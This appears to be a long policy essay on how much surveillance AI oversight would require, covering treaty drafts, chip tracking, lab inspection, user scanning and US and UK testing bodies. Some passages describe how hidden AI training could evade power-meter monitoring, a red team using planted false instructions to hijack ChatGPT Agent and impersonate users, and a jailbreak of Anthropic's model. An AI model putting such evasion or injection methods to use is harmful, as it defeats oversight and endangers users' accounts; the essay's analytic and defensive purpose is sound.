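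In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a threatening technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. He is sure, though, that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't think the problem is that Anthropic's leaders are lying about the danger. By that standard of duty, the company's lobbying is itself a safety matter, and a weak bill counts against Anthropic even if it costs startups nothing.

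## How much surveillance would AI oversight require?

A limit on AI development works only if somebody can check who is developing what. Critics fear that these checks would spread from a few data centres to everyone who owns a computer, and they often trace the idea of such broad monitoring to a paper by Nick Bostrom.

### Bostrom's black ball

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which a student could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Civilisation in that world could not last if even one person in a million wanted to do so.

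Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve problems between states, and people's motives vary enough that a few would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves.

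If a devastating bomb were easy to make, society could survive only if police stopped anyone who began making one. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the tags and monitoring fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

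Bostrom doesn't recommend building such a surveillance system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, warns that despots could use the system to survive rebellions, and writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." When a reader raised this point against a critique called *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, the critic conceded that Bostrom gives one reason for surveillance but no final verdict.

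But the connection critics draw between AI safety and surveillance has a basis in Bostrom's work. He calls the protection that surveillance offers "a considerable reason in favor" of it. He also argues that waiting for a clear danger is risky, because the system would take years to build and a black ball (a technology that by default destroys civilization) might arrive with little warning. This reasoning supports creating the means of total surveillance before anyone has shown a need for them.

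Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" discusses AI only briefly, mostly as software used to monitor people. The panopticon it describes is a response to a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. For dangers that depend on scarce equipment, Bostrom suggests narrower controls. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Oversight of AI can stay similarly narrow as long as dangerous AI needs rare equipment.

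### Thiel, Belrose and the replies

Peter Thiel explained his objection in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. He discussed two novels from around 1900 in which the Antichrist takes over the world by unexplained means, and offered fear as the explanation. Since 1945, he argued, people have been frightened enough of weapons to consider a world government. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, such a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". In his view, nobody would want that for its own sake, but people might accept it to avoid Armageddon. Subjects of a world state would also have nowhere to flee. Thiel thinks we should worry about both catastrophe and tyranny, but more about tyranny, because almost nobody worries about it.

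The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Peter Thiel that technology from Palantir, the surveillance company Thiel co-founded, could be a tool for the Antichrist, according to Reason. Lichtenberg points out that the Antichrist Thiel describes closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments, and that the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with people they consider the Antichrist's helpers.

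The weakest part of the argument is the claim that stopping dangerous AI requires watching every keystroke. That follows only if people can build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, made a more careful version of the argument in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Most of the essay is about pauses that only some countries observe, which Belrose expected to push research underground or abroad. Belrose added that the kind of government required to enforce a global moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Many safety advocates already count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, so they have to argue that a moratorium would reduce the overall risk of such catastrophes.

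*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes centralising chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers. It acknowledges that governments could abuse such a system, but argues that the present course is worse because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. The paper also points out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. It suggests narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

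This reply persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that will see new state powers with little benefit. American precedents also give the reply little support, since the Patriot Act's emergency powers outlasted the emergency. The danger depends on what officials would be allowed to look at, which differs greatly between monitoring chips, laboratories and users.

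### Watching the chips

Governments or international inspectors would keep a register of AI chips, check where they were and visit the buildings that housed them. They would learn how much computing power each company had, so most of the privacy at stake would be commercial.

A register of AI chips is practical because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

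A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the message has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location down to a region. These checks reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips to deter smuggling.

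Inspectors could look for AI training by measuring a datacentre's electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the meter caught at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tested eight ways of hiding it, and the only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of runs. In small-scale training, it also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

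Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on real hardware, using a coil outside the chip to measure the current supplied to it. After being trained to recognize idling and inference (running a finished model), the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "normal" work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, so someone trustworthy has to be present when those recordings are made. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) offers another classifier as a "minimally invasive" option for regulators. None of these methods involves reading anyone's messages.

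Rules on remote access to chips affect individuals more directly. A company can rent chips in another country, so governments want cloud providers to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. Providers would collect names, addresses and payment details, much as banks do. Without a minimum rental size, such a rule would also cover a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

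### Watching the laboratories

Sensors can detect that training is taking place, but inspectors have to look inside the company to learn whether researchers are making a model safer or more capable.

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's frontier companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. They could also direct AI agents to search all this material for violations.

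This would let governments enforce much more specific rules than a limit on training compute. Inspectors could check whether the largest computing jobs involved AI designing its own successor, restrict how long agents work without supervision, or allow training for medicine but not for other purposes.

Inspectors would monitor the companies' employees. Scher and colleagues (2025), in the full text of their draft agreement, put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Thiel's fear of a government that monitors keystrokes would therefore come true for thousands of people at these companies, rather than for billions. Inspectors would also see office messages unrelated to AI, including those about sick leave, complaints about managers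 and plans to form a union. An American engineer might reasonably object to a Chinese official reading these messages, and a Chinese engineer might have more to fear if their own government had a copy.

The proposal answers concerns about secrecy by arguing that rivals would learn most trade secrets anyway, because staff move between companies, spies can bribe or coerce them, and states can break into the networks. This may reassure governments more than shareholders, and it doesn't address engineers' privacy.

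Supporters compare the plan to nuclear disarmament, in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. Uppsala University researchers (2026) point out where such comparisons fail. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier laboratory may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't hire people who understand the work would have to rely on the companies' explanations or on AI.

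### Watching the users

Private companies already do the most personal monitoring. Software scans users' conversations with chatbots, human reviewers read some of the conversations it flags, and the company may then ban the user or contact the police. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. The company said it wasn't referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

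The procedure failed in Canada. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. After the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

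Reports about child abuse are far more common. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI sent 75,027 of them to the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. American law requires companies to report child abuse material when they find it. Companies also scan for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities.

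Fear of superintelligence had little to do with any of these cases. Murder, child abuse and hacking would have created pressure to scan conversations even if nobody had warned of extinction. But the safety movement's concerns about biological weapons did lead to more monitoring of ordinary users. In May 2025, because of its policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic added classifiers that check conversations with its strongest model for help with such weapons. The following month OpenAI wrote that it might notify the police about egregious biological misuse.

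Even an accurate scanner makes many mistakes at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week, it would send 8,000 innocent people's conversations to reviewers weekly. When a company responds to a tragedy by lowering its threshold for police referrals, more of these people will be referred.

Treaty advocates argue that stopping AI development early would reduce the need for such scanning. Scher and colleagues write that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to control both how people use it and who trains the next one, which would take "more invasive measures". In the notes to their draft, they judged that models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Amodei thought that had changed by September 2026, when he called for a slowdown. An agreement signed now would probably have to cover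 what people ask AI to do, at least inside the laboratories.

### Sixteen chips

The MIRI draft is the most detailed treaty proposal. Under it, any connected group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be housed in a registered, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would also require advance approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban would begin at 10²³.

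Suppose that someone keeps 16 H100s in a private office, exactly at the limit. With 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and imprecise method, each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that capacity. The cluster's speed is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

To reach 10²⁴ operations, it would have to run for 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years.

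| Limit in the draft | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Ban on training new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

At the slower rate used to calculate the cost of a run at California's threshold, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the last figure would be about five years. At either rate, few people would secretly train a forbidden new model this way. The limit on older models is much weaker, because an owner of 16 unregistered chips could break it in about ten weeks and many powerful older models are free to download.

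The rule wouldn't apply to someone with a gaming computer. A university department with two servers of eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit and so exempt, but a third server in the same building would bring it under the rule. A single eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be covered. The draft therefore covers many universities, trading firms and small cloud companies, as well as frontier laboratories. It would ban training on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

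For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to give officials all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patient records for two weeks with 16 H100s, inspectors could look at those records, even though the patients might never have used AI. Inspectors couldn't take copies away, and the draft provides for access logs and exemptions for medical technology.

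Who gets the information depends on the version of the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but assigns oversight to a new international agency. That agency would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A council of 15 countries would vote on inspections of suspicious sites. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the coalition, each with a veto. Its technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered, to help their intelligence agencies verify compliance. Two rivals might insist on this arrangement because it makes cheating harder to cover up, but it is also much closer to what Thiel and Belrose fear.

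### When the limits have to fall

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty's limits would have to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, when the rule would cover anyone who owns a single H100.

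Inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing rule violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first. Most of the figures in this table are theirs. The last column assumes that a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100s today and that this number falls by two-thirds each year.

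| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres with at least this much power | Years until this is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 335 to 1,325 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4.2 |

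One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records, where one that draws 0.1 megawatts looks like millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Investigators could still search those records, but they would have to examine many innocent businesses to find a few such sites.

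Sales records help more. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That is enough for several very large secret projects, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

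*Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 chips and nobody is hiding one. That figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the paper leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would matter more as the limits fell.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their limits would not hold if algorithms kept improving. They write that "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with funding, teaching or publishing such research. Officials could interview researchers who had worked in the area, track where they were employed and place auditors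 in some organisations.

The treaty avoids monitoring everyone's computer by monitoring people who know how to improve AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Any of them could come up with a new method that needs only a few ordinary computers. A ban on publishing ideas also restricts speech, unlike a register of chips. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against the research ban, and the draft's safeguards for it are weak.

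### Checking without reading

Some researchers hope to replace inspectors with programs that reveal only whether someone has followed the rules. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that a developer runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other side receives the result with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program beforehand to check that it keeps no other information, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget what they saw.

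To enforce a limit on training, the developer's computers would produce cryptographic commitments as they worked, which are short codes calculated from the data and the state of the model. The codes reveal nothing about either, but they no longer match if anyone changes either one later. The developer would then declare what it had trained and bring its data to a secure data centre that both sides guarded. A computer there would check the data against the codes and run the agreed tests, and the inspectors would learn only the results.

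A computer could check a developer's training records without repeating the whole training run. If the developer had falsified 1% of the records and the computer checked 300 at random, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all the false ones.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organisations can run jointly inspected code on each other's private data without revealing the data, using the kind of hardware protection found in recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks this protection is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. A stronger system would take a few years to develop. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate two to five years for built-in chip controls that could resist tampering by a capable state.

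*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes equipment that could soon be added to existing data centres. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure everyone had installed the devices correctly. For the next few years, then, an agreement between rival powers would need people on site, and AI company staff would have less privacy than the technology may eventually allow.

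These methods stop an inspector from learning more than the agreed program reveals, but governments choose the program. If two governments both wanted to know which customers were asking about protests, they could agree on a program that revealed this.

### A few buildings or everyone

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would monitor researchers' employment, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both. The proposals also differ in how much computing power would trigger supervision. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence at 10¹⁸ operations a second, the speed of about 1,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets its threshold at a tenth of that and would also require cloud companies to identify their customers.

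| Proposal or practice | Where supervision starts | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A training run of 10²⁶ operations | Almost nobody's, since companies write their own reports |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | Frontier AI companies | Thousands of employees |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s | Mainly data centre operators and AI developers |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | Smaller operators and cloud customers |
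| MIRI draft | More than 16 H100s | Small institutions, AI researchers and people in the training data |
| Scanning for misuse | Any conversation | Every user of the service |

Thiel's picture of a government that reads every keystroke does not fit most of these proposals. Power meters and chip registers can cover the largest data centres while collecting little information about individuals. The scanning of conversations affects the most people. Companies adopted it without any treaty, and governments could extend it using their existing powers over AI models.

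The critics' case gets stronger the longer a restriction has to last. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 H100s today and that number fell by two-thirds each year, it would reach about 10,000 in two years, and sites of that size are hard to find. Inspectors could enforce a two-year slowdown by watching large data centres and the companies that use them. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which inspectors could not enforce by watching only large sites unless the research that lowers the chip requirement stopped too.

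## Government testing bodies and their ties to safety groups

A few governments have small offices that test AI models, mostly with the developers' consent, but none yet has the kind of inspectors those treaties would need. Britain and the United States both announced their offices in November 2023 as AI safety institutes and have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

### From safety to security

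The British institute grew out of a taskforce whose advisory board, announced in September 2023, included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as well as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. When ministers later renamed the institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and told it to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces.

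The American institute took much the same course. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the AI industry's main point of contact in government. The memorandum also required the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign computers, to run classified tests of how well models could help with cyberattacks. A month later the institute set up a taskforce on national security testing with the Pentagon, the NSA and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

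Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He then gave the centre duties that were mostly about national security, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models.

Security agencies are involved because testers need their expertise. To find out whether a model gives correct advice about nerve agents, a tester needs somebody who knows the right answer, and many of those people work for defence or intelligence agencies. Advocates who asked governments to test for such dangers were in practice asking for those agencies to take part. The critics are right that this was the effect, whether or not the advocates intended it.

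CAISI has become weaker. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of the federal standards agency NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. If the centre doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell whether it has favoured a company or helped a spy agency more than it should.

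Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI [sic] partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. Scale AI, which made the test, also sells AI to the Pentagon.

### What a company hands over

In September 2025 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a government test in which CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers early access, helped them understand how the agent worked, and let them attack it after release. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick that fed the agent false instructions. About half the time, this let them take control of the computer the agent was using. They could also impersonate the user on websites where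 the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Britain's institute had deeper access because it was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave it prototypes of new safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal rules on what to block, and the written reasoning of the program that monitors for violations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

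Anyone who stole this material would learn a lot about getting past OpenAI's defences, but little about its customers. Such a test therefore puts privacy at much less risk than scanning users' conversations does. The larger worry is that a government could see a dangerous capability before anyone else and decide to use it.

Neither institute could have stopped OpenAI from releasing the product. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, and they continue a process that began under Biden.

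In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a larger role in testing AI systems. At the start of his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security design a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, on terms that protect their secrets. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

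Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order doesn't specify any safety tests. The order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners", who get a model early to secure critical infrastructure. A bank or software company on that list could use the model before its competitors. Early access benefits large firms more plainly than the test does, since officials are unlikely to consider a startup critical infrastructure.

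The NSA has a conflict of interest as a tester because it both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and used it for spying. After somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, other hackers built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. An agency with 30 days of exclusive access to a model that finds such flaws would also be tempted to keep them secret and use them. The NSA is not publicly known to have used a capability it discovered in a safety test. It also has less need to, because it can get models as a customer. Insurance Journal notes that the agency kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon moved to drop the company.

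### Eighteen days in June

Trump's order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The Commerce Department required a licence for two new models ten days after the order.

The models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to fewer customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards (a jailbreak) that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury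 Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about other companies' models.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The official letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

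Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies Lutnick's letter as an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited two provisions as the legal basis. One covers exports that would help military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the order covered nearly all foreigners, wherever they came from, and identified no military-intelligence use. Gizmodo adds that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

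The main legal question is whether a person who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Sending a foreigner the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably be an export, but users never receive them. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology, such as those containing the information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

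The department's remaining argument is that access to a model is as good as a copy, because a rival can train its own model on thousands of answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the department's 2016 rule did not treat "potential access" to technology as a release, and the department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it probably would not have needed to do if the law already covered it.

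The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, removing only its models did little for security. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

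Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick allowed some companies and government agencies to use Mythos, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). A new OpenAI model had a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On June 30, Lutnick wrote that neither of Anthropic's models needed a licence any longer, which ended the restrictions after 18 days (Cyber Security News, 2026). Selected companies and agencies therefore regained access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than the public version, before the public version returned.

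Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes it as unprecedented. Lutnick used trade law, so the state switched off a model without the safety laws that critics warn would give it that power. In Nolan's account, Amazon raised the alarm, not CAISI, though Cyber Security News says that NSA reviewers also raised concerns.

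But safety warnings did help prepare the way for the letter. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Lutnick used that power without the assessment or the protection. Officials cited national security to justify an exceptional measure, which is securitisation in the plain sense. The episode fits very badly with the idea that Anthropic had captured its regulator.

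### The accord and its auditors

Over the summer the government and the companies moved towards voluntary measures. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the two were working on secret safety measures, and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Members of Congress attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". Officials have leverage over a company that offers safety measures to protect its contracts, but those contracts also give officials a reason not to ask for too much.

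The public result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

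The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting in December. By December 31, 2026, each has to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. The controls are meant to ensure that models don't enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

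These commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Before 2008, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many bonds that later failed. An AI auditor whose client can replace it will face similar pressure. To resist it, an auditor would need a contract that the company couldn't easily end and a duty to report to someone outside the company.

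The accord places no burden on startups, so it isn't the barrier to entry that Sacks warned about. It does suit the large companies, because it requires little of them and lets them say that somebody is supervising them. Amodei, who had just asked for evaluators with the same access as employees, signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks had opposed such requests, and his view of regulation arguably prevailed in September. He said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

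The task force's leadership is better evidence for critics of the security state. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and therefore oversees AI safety. The vice chairmen are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which funds the campaign against state AI laws. None of the four came from a safety group.

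### Safety as administration

The accord resembles the routine auditing that Chen warned about in 2023. In Murakawa's history of American policing, reformers could eventually object only to what she calls the "administrative quality" of searches, arrests and executions. Chen expected AI safety to leave critics of the technology in the same position.

Chen was responding to a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave around the time of the first AI safety summit. Harris defined safety broadly enough to include both threats to all humanity and harm to particular communities. Chen thought this was clever politics that would favour the people worried about extinction, who had more money and better connections. Chen objects only to campaigning under the name "AI safety", not to making AI safe.

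Much of this came true. The British institute stopped working on bias, CAISI concentrates on weapons and hacking, and the six companies promised a team, an auditor, a timetable and a committee meeting. None of these helps a warehouse worker find out why software cut her shifts.

The cause is less clear. Biden's 2023 order on AI included measures on housing, work and education alongside tests of powerful models, so the broad definition produced something for both sides. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration dropped the work on discrimination because it disliked that work, and there is little reason to think the work would have survived under another name. Chen would have a stronger case if legislators had been ready to limit data collection and had passed an audit law instead, but Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone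 there talked about extinction.

### Evaluators and censors

The Foundation for Freedom Online, whose director Mike Benz worked in the State Department during Trump's first term, makes its accusation from the right. It argues that AI evaluators are repeating the history of social media moderation, in which experts who claimed to be neutral used government ties and alarming news stories to become overseers of public speech. It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission tests, safety groups publicise frightening results, foundations pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear leads people to demand more evaluators.

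Some of the facts are right. RAND has run research centres for the Air Force, the Army and the office of the defence secretary for decades, so the claim that it gets more than half its money from the federal government is plausible and may understate the share. RAND and METR did work together on Canary, a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The Audacious Project, which gathers money from wealthy donors, announced about $38 million for Canary in 2024.

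The foundation describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator but leaves out that METR has also tested OpenAI's models. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. The word "commission" is therefore misleading in METR's case, but the policy doesn't make METR independent, because a company that dislikes its reports can withdraw the access.

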